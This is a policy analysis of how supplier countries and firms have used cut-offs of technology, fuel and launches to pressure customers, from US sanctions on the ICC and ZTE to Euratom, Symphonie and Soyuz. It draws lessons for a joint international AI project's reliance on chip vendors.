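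The United States sanctioned ten more judges and prosecutors in 2025. Microsoft had changed its policy by then, and it reportedly did not cut off the email accounts of the four judges sanctioned in June. The sanctions had more effect on the judges' private lives. The French judge Nicolas Guillou lost accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost credit cards and her Amazon and Google accounts. In The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026), Prost and a colleague vowed that this would not affect the court's work.

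Some European companies also stopped dealing with the judges, although the sanctions did not directly bind them. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal website, gives the example of a European bank that closes a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its American business. Lawyers call this overcompliance. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's service providers to try to prevent it.

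On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed it would move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The move covered about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform*. By 25 September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. That was 19 months after the first sanctions and nearly 11 months after the announcement. The court had also made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance.

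In a different account, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Microsoft ended its relationship with the International Criminal Court because of the sanctions (*Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США*, 2026). The Russian technology publication CNews reported that the court was in any case planning to give up every system owned by a company under American jurisdiction (*Больше никакой Америки*, 2026).

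Buying from European suppliers did not fully solve the court's problem. CNews also reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had turned down contracts with the court because it too feared American sanctions.

### Sanctions on the whole court

In August 2026 the United States sanctioned the president of the International Criminal Court (ICC), Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). It sanctioned the court itself on 9 October. *'Piece by piece'* (Lee and Quell, 2026) reports that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies, financial services and the dollar, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it.

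Other reports suggest a milder effect on the International Criminal Court. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury issued a licence that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a report from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. The Sputnik article says the licence has no end date, whereas *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the European Commission to act "before the licence expires". There may be two licences, one for winding down contracts and one for software.

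An open-ended licence would be a relief to the court's IT department, but Washington could withdraw it at any time. The power to withdraw it would give Washington more leverage than a complete ban, which it can impose only once.

The American aim has been partly punishment and partly control. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said either the court would end its threats "or we will end the ICC", and told allies to join in. In December 2025 an American official had told Reuters that Washington wanted the court to change its founding treaty so that it could not prosecute Trump and senior officials, and to drop its investigations of Israeli leaders and of American troops in Afghanistan. These demands were an attempt to control the court, because the treaty leaves decisions about whom to investigate to its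 prosecutor and judges.

Akane publicly promised that the court would "continue to fully discharge its mandate", and three sanctioned judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Investigations continued, but work in the prosecutor's office slowed in the first months of 2025 because it was unclear what might violate the sanctions.

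The allies' response has been weaker than the court would like. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five EU members issued a joint statement of strong disagreement. The EU could also use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but had not done so as of early November. The Dutch foreign minister has called using it the "nuclear option" and said that the six-month delay "creates scope for dialogue".

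Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the technology of the International Criminal Court (ICC), suggested to Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, that Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot". If so, other international bodies could face similar treatment. A joint AI project would have fewer enemies than a court that issues arrest warrants for heads of government, but it would depend much more on American suppliers. The ICC could replace its word processor with a free German one, but no comparable replacement exists for an Nvidia cluster.

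### Two more of Microsoft's customers

Sanctions imposed outside a supplier's home country can also lead it to cut off a customer. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49 percent. Within days Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams. Nayara complained that Microsoft had given no notice and had locked it out of its own data, even though it had paid for the licences and neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

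Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services before the court ruled, roughly a week after cutting them off. The EU hadn't changed its sanctions, and Nayara had conceded nothing. Microsoft had apparently decided that it had first read its obligations too cautiously, or that a public fight in one of its largest markets wasn't worth having.

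Two months later, Microsoft restricted another customer without any government telling it to. In May, Microsoft (2025) had said that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a new review, and on 25 September Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to the unit.

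Microsoft acted under its contract, whose standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft says it never looked at the customer's files during the review and relied on its own records, such as financial statements and internal messages. A cloud company can therefore learn enough to act against a customer even if the customer has encrypted all its data.

The unit had about seven weeks between the first article and the cut-off. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data soon after that article appeared and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft asked for no policy change in return for restoring the service and continued to supply other parts of the Israeli defence ministry.

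### Cut-offs in the chip industry

Among these customers, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE gave in most completely. In 2017 it admitted to selling American technology to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. Because ZTE depended on American chips, it stopped its main operations within about three weeks.

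President Trump intervened after a request from China's president, and the department lifted the ban in July. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, and had to replace its board and senior management. It also had to pay for a compliance team, chosen by the department, to work inside the company for ten years. The ban was imposed as a punishment, but it also gave a supplier state a say in who ran the company. ZTE brought the ban on largely through its own conduct, by breaking a settlement over sales to Iran, which no joint project has done. Still, the case shows how much an organisation will agree to when its supplies have stopped.

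In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences for exports of chip-design software to China, effective immediately. Synopsys told its staff to halt sales and services in China, and Chinese customers lost access to updates and support.

The department withdrew the requirement at the beginning of July, about six weeks later, as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to approve exports of rare earths. China could negotiate this because the United States needed the rare earths. The customers had not caused the cutoff and could not have ended it. A joint project could be in the same position if its members' governments got into a trade dispute with Washington.

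The limits on servicing ASML's machines in China have lasted longer but had less effect. In October 2022, new US rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. The Dutch government also requires licences for some servicing and spare parts. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the government planned to let some of these licences expire.

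These limits were meant to slow China down, not to win a concession from the chip makers, and they did not stop the factories. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing a fairly advanced processor for Huawei on machines it had bought earlier, and China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. China also spent heavily on replacements. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced working chips.

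### Nexperia and Ukraine

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and packages most of its chips in China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself a veto over the company's main decisions, saying that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive.

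China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers were not involved in the dispute and had little warning. Within weeks, Honda had to stop production at a Mexican factory because it was short of parts that cost very little. China started to grant exemptions in early November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Supplies did not return to normal immediately because the two halves of the company were still in dispute.

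China's ban helped to reverse a decision that the Dutch government had made about Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands. Dutch court documents published in October showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June, before the ban, that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape American export restrictions. The Dutch government said it had acted for its own reasons, which may be true. Even so, an allied government might give a joint AI project similar advice about its director.

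In March 2025, after a public argument between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States also put pressure on Ukraine by pausing military aid and then intelligence sharing. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government system that distributes Maxar's images. Maxar's separate contracts with other customers continued.

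On 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed aid and intelligence. The images were only part of the pressure, so nobody can say how much they contributed. Ukraine relied more on European intelligence afterwards, but no other ally could quickly supply as much. Reuters had reported in February that American negotiators also raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, the satellite internet service, if Ukraine did not sign a minerals deal. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, denied the report.

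### Which threats worked

| Case | Who decided | How long it lasted | What the other side conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | US government | Since February 2025 | Nothing in public |
| Nayara | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | About a week | Nothing |
| Israeli military unit | Microsoft | No known end | Nothing |
| ZTE | US government | Three months | Its board, $1.4 billion and outside monitors |
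| Chip-design software | US government | About six weeks | Rare-earth exports, in a wider deal |
| ASML servicing | US and Dutch governments | Since 2022 | Nothing |
| Nexperia's exports | Chinese government | About a month before exemptions | The Dutch order, suspended |
| Satellite images for Ukraine | US government | Days | Acceptance of a ceasefire proposal |

Four of these eight cut-offs ended with a concession, and governments imposed all four. In three of the others (Nayara, the Israeli unit and ASML's customers), nobody had asked the customer to change a policy in return for supply. The ICC is the only customer that faced a clear demand and did not concede.

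The court's resistance is only weak evidence that a joint project would resist too. The court could not stop investigating powerful people without giving up its purpose, and it could replace most of what it lost. Demands on a laboratory, such as delaying one release, would probably be smaller and easier to accept.

How quickly the restrictions took effect also seems to have mattered. ZTE, the carmakers and Ukraine were all harmed within days or weeks. The limits on ASML's servicing worked slowly, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up on machines and parts. Owning hardware should likewise give a project more time to respond.

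Nearly every affected customer looked for other suppliers, but how hard it was to switch depended on what they were replacing. Nayara found a new email provider within days, while the ICC took almost a year to replace its office software. China has spent many years and a great deal of money trying to replace ASML. The Dutch government, which was not a target itself, is building an open-source workplace for its civil servants, partly because of what happened to Khan's email account, according to *Wenn Microsoft das Postfach sperrt* (2026).

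### Firms acting alone and firms under orders

A company acting alone controls only its own products, so the Israeli unit could turn to Amazon when Microsoft dropped it. US sanctions on Guillou, however, led Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal all to close the judge's accounts. A second American cloud provider therefore protects a project against a change in Microsoft's policy but not against a change in US policy.

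Companies are also easier to influence. Press reports and employee protests pushed Microsoft into its Israeli review, and a lawsuit was enough to get Nayara reconnected. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut customers off. That is believable. The Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States was on hold in February 2026, but Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave both said they were continuing their British investments, which gives the claim some support.

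Microsoft also pledged in April 2025 to contest any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, including in court, Fortune reported. According to The Stack, it promised to arrange for European partners to keep services running if a court made it stop. These promises are useful, but they address a shutdown of Microsoft's cloud operations in Europe, whereas the ICC's trouble began with a lawful order against one person, which Microsoft didn't fight in court.

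### What the news leaves out

The table omits threats that worked without becoming public, so the success rate of one half among its cases can't be taken as the rate for all threats.

News reports of cut-offs are not enough to tell how often threats work, because customers may also give in quietly or refuse without consequences. Suppose supplier states made 100 demands, and newspapers reported that ten customers refused and lost their supplies, after which four of them gave in. If another 70 customers gave in quietly and 20 refused without consequences, threats worked 74 times. If only 5 gave in quietly and 85 refused without consequences, threats worked 9 times.

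The number of cut-offs is also a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary customer. Thousands of public bodies outside the United States use American cloud services, and journalists don't report on uninterrupted service. Several of the targets in these cases were rivals of the state that acted, or had Russian or Chinese owners, which might not be true of a joint project among allies.

Even when a threat is public, it can be hard to tell whether it influenced a decision. The first Trump administration sanctioned Khan's predecessor as ICC prosecutor in 2020 over the investigation of American troops in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. That September Khan, newly in office, announced that the investigation would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State and give American conduct lower priority. He cited limited resources and the scale of the other crimes, but critics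 suspected that American pressure had worked. The public record is consistent with both explanations, and the later sanctions on Khan do not show which is right.

Quiet pressure usually becomes public by accident. The public learned of the American advice about Nexperia's chief executive four months later, and only because the company's dispute went to court.

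## Earlier joint projects that relied on one supplier country

News reports miss most of the quiet pressure that suppliers apply, but governments eventually open their archives. The records of older disputes show what the supplier's officials wanted from a customer and sometimes how much influence they thought they had. During the Cold War, European governments relied on the United States for fast computers, reactor fuel and satellite launches. Later, the partners in the International Space Station relied on Russia to carry their crews. These customers all had reason to fear that the supplier would gain a say in their projects, and each paid for an alternative.

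### American supercomputers at the CEA and CERN

In 1964 the American company Control Data introduced the 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, and France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted one. The CEA did civil research, but its military applications division designed nuclear weapons, and the United States did not want France to have an independent nuclear force.

In August 1963, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), President Kennedy made all American assistance to France depend on its nuclear policy and its integration into NATO. The White House put the policy in writing in April 1964 in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294*, under which Washington would oppose any new nuclear force not assigned to NATO.

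In late 1964 the United States was considering French requests for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 and for two computers. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk recommended sending the uranium because it would make little difference to the French programme, a 1959 agreement covered it, and France would see a refusal as a broken promise. No agreement between governments covered the computers, so Rusk mainly considered whether blocking them would hamper the French enough to justify interfering in trade. The 1959 agreement therefore made it harder for Washington to refuse the uranium, even though Washington opposed the French programme.

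The United States refused the computer licence in May 1965. France did not give in, and in 1966 it left NATO's integrated military command. That October the two countries' finance ministers, Michel Debré and Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civil side buy American machines but still barred the weapons division. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and a large IBM in 1968. The United States thus decided which CEA staff could use the CEA's own computers, but it didn't get the change in nuclear policy that Kennedy had asked for, and France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

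The ban on computers for weapons design was still in force in 1975, when the CEA ordered a newer Control Data machine, the 7600, for that purpose. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Henry Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered what the United States might ask for in return. Some officials wanted France to sign the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought France would almost certainly refuse, because the treaty mattered far more to it than a single computer. They thought it more realistic to ask for stricter rules on French nuclear exports, but still saw "probably not enough leverage in the sale of one computer".

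The U.S. government had told IBM in 1974 not to pursue French interest in a computer for weapons work, and IBM objected strongly when it learned that Control Data had an order. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt therefore suggested allowing one large computer and letting France choose the maker. A supplier state can't easily make a private exception for one firm when several of its firms want the same sale.

In 1976, Kissinger recommended approval in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, because a refusal might slow the French programme but would not stop it. He also proposed telling the French president in person, hoping the favour would encourage France to cooperate on nuclear exports. By then the officials expected to gain more by supplying the machine than by withholding it.

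France also tried to build its own computer industry, partly because it had been refused the computer it wanted and partly because the American company General Electric had taken over Bull, France's largest computer maker, in 1964. The government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966, created a new company called CII, and spent hundreds of millions of francs on it. But as Mounier-Kuhn notes, the plan aimed mainly at mid-sized business computers, and the proposed large machine, the P4, remained very vague. The plan therefore never produced a replacement for the computer France had been refused.

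*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that the French state had hoped to create a normal industry but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer. France meanwhile kept buying foreign machines, and by 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. In 1976 CII merged with the partly American Honeywell-Bull.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, obtained a CDC 6600 computer much more easily. The machine arrived on 14 January 1965, four months before the US government refused the French atomic energy commission (CEA) a licence to buy one, and ran until 1975. The US government objected to weapons design rather than to French users. France was a founding member of CERN, so French physicists could share a machine there that their own government's laboratory was not allowed to buy.

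CERN also had the more ordinary problem of depending on its vendor, Control Data, for a working computer. It had bought a pre-production model that needed major repairs, with a two-month shutdown in 1968. Control Data lent it smaller computers in the meantime, and CERN sent some of its work elsewhere.

### Rules on who could use a supercomputer

By the 1980s American officials also wanted to control which nationalities could use supercomputers. They feared that visiting scientists from communist countries would use the machines for military work that they could not do at home. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers that the CIA later released in part, reports that Japan had agreed to export supercomputers only if nationals of countries under the Western embargo were denied access. American exports carried the same condition, and no other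 country made supercomputers, so buyers could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

According to the papers, this was a rule for all supercomputer exports, including those to allies, and it also covered Chinese nationals. Japan enforced it strictly at home too, and had already turned down about three dozen visa applications. In September 1985, the American Institute of Physics magazine *Physics Today* reported that West Germany and Britain also had agreements with Washington on access.

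American universities resisted a similar rule. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for new supercomputer centres, wanted them to restrict Soviet and Chinese researchers, but university administrators refused to sign. Two centres accepted a weaker clause that bound them to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. Illinois and Cornell rejected even that, and the foundation dropped it for them. Foreign buyers were therefore accepting a condition that the US government could not yet impose on its own country's universities. Officials warned in the secret papers that the agreements with Japan and Germany would be hard to maintain unless the United States applied similar restrictions at home.

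There is less evidence of how the condition worked at CERN. Hearns (2018), in a mailing-list message titled *A little Data News*, recalled being a graduate student there in 1986, when CERN bought an American Cray supercomputer. Until then, anyone could walk into the computer centre. The export conditions required a lock and access cards, and users had to sign a promise not to let Russian colleagues use the machine or to run programs for them. Some details may be wrong, since this is one person's memory after more than thirty years, but the account closely matches the official papers.

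If Hearns is right, the United States changed the working rules of CERN, a treaty organisation in which it had no vote. American officials would have decided which of the laboratory's scientific partners could use its best computer, and those partners had long included Soviet physicists. CERN's member states and research stayed the same. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to accelerator chips has a similar purpose, although it allows limited use without a licence.

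### Euratom and American uranium

Six European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, to develop nuclear power together. Most modern reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. In 1958 the United States was the only Western country that could enrich uranium on a large scale, using plants left over from its weapons programme.

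The United States first offered Euratom generous terms. Under an agreement signed in November 1958, it promised up to 30 tonnes of uranium-235 over twenty years and lent Euratom $135 million to help build reactors of American design. The agreement let Euratom run its own inspections. Europeans also did not need American permission to reprocess the used fuel, a step that separates out plutonium that can be used in new fuel or in weapons.

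Cheap fuel helped American reactor designs win in Europe. France had developed reactors that ran on natural uranium but switched to the American type in 1969. Each new American-type plant would need enriched uranium for decades, so accepting the offer of cheap fuel increased Europe's dependence.

A shortage caused trouble before any political demand did. In 1973 the American authorities began requiring customers to commit to buying reactor fuel about eight years ahead and to pay part of the price in advance. In July 1974 they stopped taking new orders because their plants were fully booked. European electricity companies planning reactors could no longer be sure of getting fuel from the United States, even though nobody had singled out Europe.

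After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978. The Act required the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that the United States would have a say in reprocessing. Euratom could keep receiving fuel for two years only if it agreed within thirty days to negotiate. France objected to reopening the agreement, the deadline passed, and the United States stopped shipments in April. Shipments resumed in July after Euratom agreed to hold discussions.

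Those discussions outlasted Euratom's two-year exemption, so President Carter extended it for another year, and later presidents renewed it every year until the old agreement expired at the end of 1995. After eighteen years, the United States gained the consent rights that Congress had wanted, in a new agreement that took effect in April 1996. But the agreement also gave American consent in advance to reprocessing in Europe, and the Europeans carried on much as before.

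The Europeans could wait because they had other sources of enriched uranium. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had signed a treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges through a company, Urenco, whose first commercial plants were running by the late 1970s. France led another group, Eurodif, which was set up in 1973 and started production in southern France in 1979. Western European customers had also begun to buy enrichment from the Soviet Union in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union was an odd choice of supplier during the Cold War, but it gave them another source while they built their own plants.

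The Eurodif enrichment plant cost billions of dollars to build and could use the output of about three nuclear reactors. Iran lent $1 billion towards it and acquired an indirect share. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the loan and the uranium until they reached a settlement in 1991. Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Eurodif made France more independent, but for Iran it replaced one foreign supplier with another. Members of a joint AI project who pay for a chip factory in another country could end up in Iran's position.

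Europe's investment in uranium enrichment eventually reversed its dependence on the United States. After the last American-owned commercial enrichment plant closed in 2013, the only large plant left in the country was in New Mexico and belonged to Urenco, a European company.

### Intelsat, Symphonie and Ariane

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as a model for a joint AI project, began in 1964 with the United States as its largest member and main supplier. The American company Comsat held 61 percent of the votes at the start and managed the system for the other members. American firms were the prime contractors for the first five generations of satellites: Hughes for the first, second and fourth, TRW for the third, and Ford Aerospace for the fifth.

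The Europeans complained that they were paying for an American space industry. Comsat answered that it bought the best satellites available, which was probably true, since no European firm had built one like them. But European firms could not gain that experience without the contracts. Hughes did give some of the work on the fourth generation of satellites to firms in Britain, France, Germany and other member countries.

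The United States drew most of its power over Intelsat from votes that the members had agreed to, at least for a few years, so most of that power was not capture in the sense used here. In 1971 the members changed this arrangement by signing a permanent agreement that capped any member's vote at 40 percent and phased out Comsat's role as manager. It also called for Intelsat to buy on quality, price and delivery time, and to spread contracts among countries when bids were equal. But new voting rules could not quickly create a European satellite industry, and American firms kept winning the main contracts.

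The United States had more influence over Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build. The two countries planned to launch them on a European rocket, Europa, but it never put a satellite into orbit, and the Europeans gave it up after another failure in November 1971. The only realistic option for France and West Germany was then to buy launches from NASA.

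The United States had a policy of protecting Intelsat from competing systems, so it agreed to launch the Symphonie satellites only if France and Germany used them for experiments and did not offer commercial services. They accepted, and NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. For about a decade the partners used them for work such as test broadcasts and links to remote areas.

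Of these cases, Symphonie comes closest to a supplier changing a joint project's purpose. France and Germany owned the satellites and had paid for them, but the country that supplied the rocket decided what they could be used for. It is hard to know how much the two governments gave up, because they had always described Symphonie partly as an experiment and had joined Intelsat, whose rules already limited competing systems. Still, they had no alternative launcher and accepted the supplier's condition in full.

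The dispute over Symphonie also helped the French government argue for a new European rocket. European governments approved Ariane in July 1973, with a budget of about 2 billion francs, or roughly half a billion dollars. France agreed to pay more than 60 percent and to lead the work. Ariane first flew in December 1979. France would probably have wanted a rocket anyway, for prestige and defence, but the dispute made the argument much easier to win.

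Ariane launched an Intelsat satellite in October 1983, and by the late 1980s it had about half of the world's commercial launch market. The United States had protected Intelsat from two experimental satellites, but it now faced a serious competitor in rockets. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of long-run loss for a dominant country that asks for too much.

### Soyuz seats on the International Space Station

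In the most recent case, the United States was Russia's customer. From July 2011, when NASA retired the Space Shuttle, until May 2020, Russia's Soyuz was the only way to carry crews to the International Space Station, which the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run together.

Russia used its position mainly to raise the price of Soyuz seats. According to NASA's inspector general, a seat cost about $21 million in 2006 and about $86 million by 2020. American consumer prices rose by only about 28 percent over that period, so the real price roughly tripled. NASA bought 70 seats for $3.9 billion. At the 2006 price, adjusted for inflation to 2020, they would have cost about $1.9 billion, so the price rises cost NASA around $2 billion.

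Russia also made a political threat in April 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, when deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin suggested that NASA use a trampoline to reach the station. Soyuz kept carrying Americans, including after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In July of that year, NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement to exchange seats.

Russia had good reasons not to carry out the threat. It needed the money, and its part of the station drew electricity from the American part. The station in turn relied on Russian engines to stay in orbit, so each side held something the other needed, much as Williamson recommended. A laboratory that only buys chips has nothing comparable to offer its supplier.

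Even so, dependence on Soyuz affected American policy. A law passed in 2000 barred NASA from paying Russia for work on the station unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran obtain missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Congress wrote an exception in 2005 so that NASA could buy seats, and extended it in 2008 and 2013. When NASA cut most contacts with Russia in 2014, it exempted the station. The United States made these exceptions because it needed the seats, and Russia did not have to demand them.

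Relying on a single supplier was also a technical risk. In October 2018 a Soyuz rocket failed two minutes after launch. The two crew members landed safely and flights resumed within two months, but a longer investigation might have left the International Space Station empty.

NASA paid two companies to build replacements. In September 2014 it awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to finish their spacecraft and fly up to six missions each. With four seats per flight, that came to 48 seats at an average of about $142 million each, including the remaining development work. Soyuz seats were cheaper, but NASA was also paying for protection against an accident or a political break, and for larger crews on the station.

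The work ran well past NASA's original target of 2015 because Congress gave the programme less money than NASA requested in the early years, and both companies then ran into technical problems. The inspector general estimated in 2016 that NASA could have avoided paying Russia nearly $1 billion if it had met the target.

| | SpaceX Crew Dragon | Boeing Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
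| Estimated price per seat | $55 million | $90 million |
| First flight with a crew | May 2020 | June 2024 |
| Result | Regular flights since November 2020 | Returned empty after thruster faults |

The seat prices are the inspector general's 2019 estimates. Boeing was the more experienced company and received the larger contract, but its spacecraft did badly. NASA judged Starliner too risky to bring home the two astronauts it had carried on its 2024 test flight. They returned with SpaceX in March 2025, nine months after launching for a visit of about a week. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order for Starliner missions from six to four and decided that the next one would carry only cargo. If NASA had chosen only Boeing in 2014, it would have depended on Soyuz for years longer.

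Boeing also gained some leverage. The inspector general found that NASA had agreed to pay it $287 million more than the original fixed prices, largely to prevent a gap in flights that NASA could have dealt with more cheaply. Boeing disputed the finding. Several NASA officials said they had wanted to keep Boeing in the programme as a second provider. If they were right, Boeing got better terms because NASA needed it to reduce its dependence on another supplier.

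NASA now depends mostly on SpaceX, a private American company. During a public quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately, much the same threat the Russian official had made eleven years earlier. Musk took it back within hours.

### What the suppliers changed

In these cases, the supplier usually affected the price or the timetable, and in several it also restricted what the customer could do with the product. No supplier expelled a member from the joint project or chose a new one.

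| Customer | What the supplier wanted | What it got | Time to build an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | A change in French nuclear policy | A ban on weapons work with the computers | Plan Calcul built no equal in ten years |
| CERN | No access for communist nationals | Apparently, signed promises from users | CERN did not try |
| Euratom | A say over reprocessing | Consent rights after 18 years, used to approve in advance | About six years for Eurodif |
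| Symphonie | No competition for Intelsat | Satellites used only for experiments | Six and a half years for Ariane |
| Space station | More money | Four times the price | Almost nine years after the Shuttle |

Recipients generally kept to American conditions on how they used what the United States supplied. The CEA kept its weapons designers off the new civil computers, as far as the record shows, and Symphonie never sold a commercial service. But the United States achieved little when it used its position as supplier to seek changes in larger policies. France kept its nuclear weapons, and Euratom continued reprocessing. This is consistent with Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's advice in 1975 that one computer was not worth enough to the French to make them change their policy.

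The difference is more worrying than reassuring for a joint AI project. A computer was a small part of the CEA's work, so a condition on using it did not affect most of that work. An AI laboratory uses accelerators for nearly all its work, so the kind of condition that buyers have accepted before could give the supplier country effective control of the laboratory.

The comparison also shows how much a project's purpose matters to the supplier state. Washington refused the CEA in May what it had let CERN have in January, because the CEA designed nuclear weapons while CERN studied particle physics. If American officials saw a joint AI project as a shared research centre, they might sell to it on fairly easy terms. If they saw its models as a source of military power outside their control, they would be more likely to restrict sales, as they did to France, an ally, for more than a decade.

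These projects are not a fair sample. They are well known because they survived and, in most cases, because someone built an impressive alternative. Governments may have abandoned other plans early after learning that a supplier would not cooperate, and such plans leave few records.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between these projects and a joint AI project is how soon a supply delay does harm. CERN used its CDC 6600 computer for ten years. Uranium does not go bad in storage, and a reactor needs new fuel only every year or so, so Euratom could withstand a three-month interruption. A laboratory at the frontier of AI needs a new generation of chips every year or two, and a similar delay could make it fall behind.

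An alternative would also have a moving target. Soyuz was a design from the 1960s, and Crew Dragon only had to carry people to the same station. Ariane had to match rockets that were improving slowly. Chips improve much faster. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.25 times the peak speed of the H100, which came out roughly two years earlier. If that rate continued, a group of governments that took six years to copy today's best chip would find that new ones had become

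2.25³ ≈ 11

times as fast. They would have to aim from the start for a chip far better than any that exists, without knowing how good the competition would be by then.

The Europeans could also build their alternatives largely without American permission. France had its own enrichment method, and Urenco developed its own centrifuges. A European accelerator made at TSMC would still fall under American export rules because of the factory tools and design software used to make it. Replacing those would be a much bigger task than building one uranium plant or one rocket.

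Buying from a rival power is also harder today. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union gave Western Europe a useful second source of uranium enrichment. The nearest equivalent for a joint AI project would be Huawei's accelerators, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. A laboratory that bought them might lose its supply of American chips before it had learned to train a large model on the Chinese ones.

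In a dispute with its chip vendor, a joint AI project would be better off than its predecessors because several companies already sell accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. The Europeans had to create Ariane because nobody else would launch their satellites freely, and they waited six years for it. A project in a dispute with Washington would not have this advantage.

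## What it costs to use more than one vendor

AMD, Google and Amazon all offer alternatives to Nvidia's accelerators, so a joint project could protect itself by buying from two firms. That would cost money in several ways. The project would place a smaller order with each vendor and might get a worse price. Its engineers would have to port their software, which means rewriting and retesting it for the second vendor's chips. Those chips might do less work per euro. The project would also need extra specialists and spare parts, and the second cluster would probably start useful work later than the first. On the other hand, competing vendors might lower their prices:

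extra cost = lost discounts + porting and testing + lower efficiency + duplicate staff and spares + delay − savings from competition

No AI laboratory seems to have published this sum for its own machines. US auditors did publish one for a fighter jet.

### The second engine for the F-35

The F-35 was also a joint project, between the United States and eight other countries. The Pentagon planned to buy two interchangeable engines for it, the F135 from Pratt & Whitney and the F136 from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. In its 2007 budget, the Pentagon proposed dropping the F136, but Congress kept most of the funding and asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to calculate the costs.

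GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) put the remaining cost of using only the F135 at $53.4 billion in 2002 prices. A second engine would add the following, depending on how the Pentagon divided its orders:

| Extra cost, $ billion | Orders split 50/50 | Orders split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the second engine's development | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Higher price per engine | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Training, spares and depots | 0.1 | 0.1 |
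| Total | 4.5 | 3.6 |

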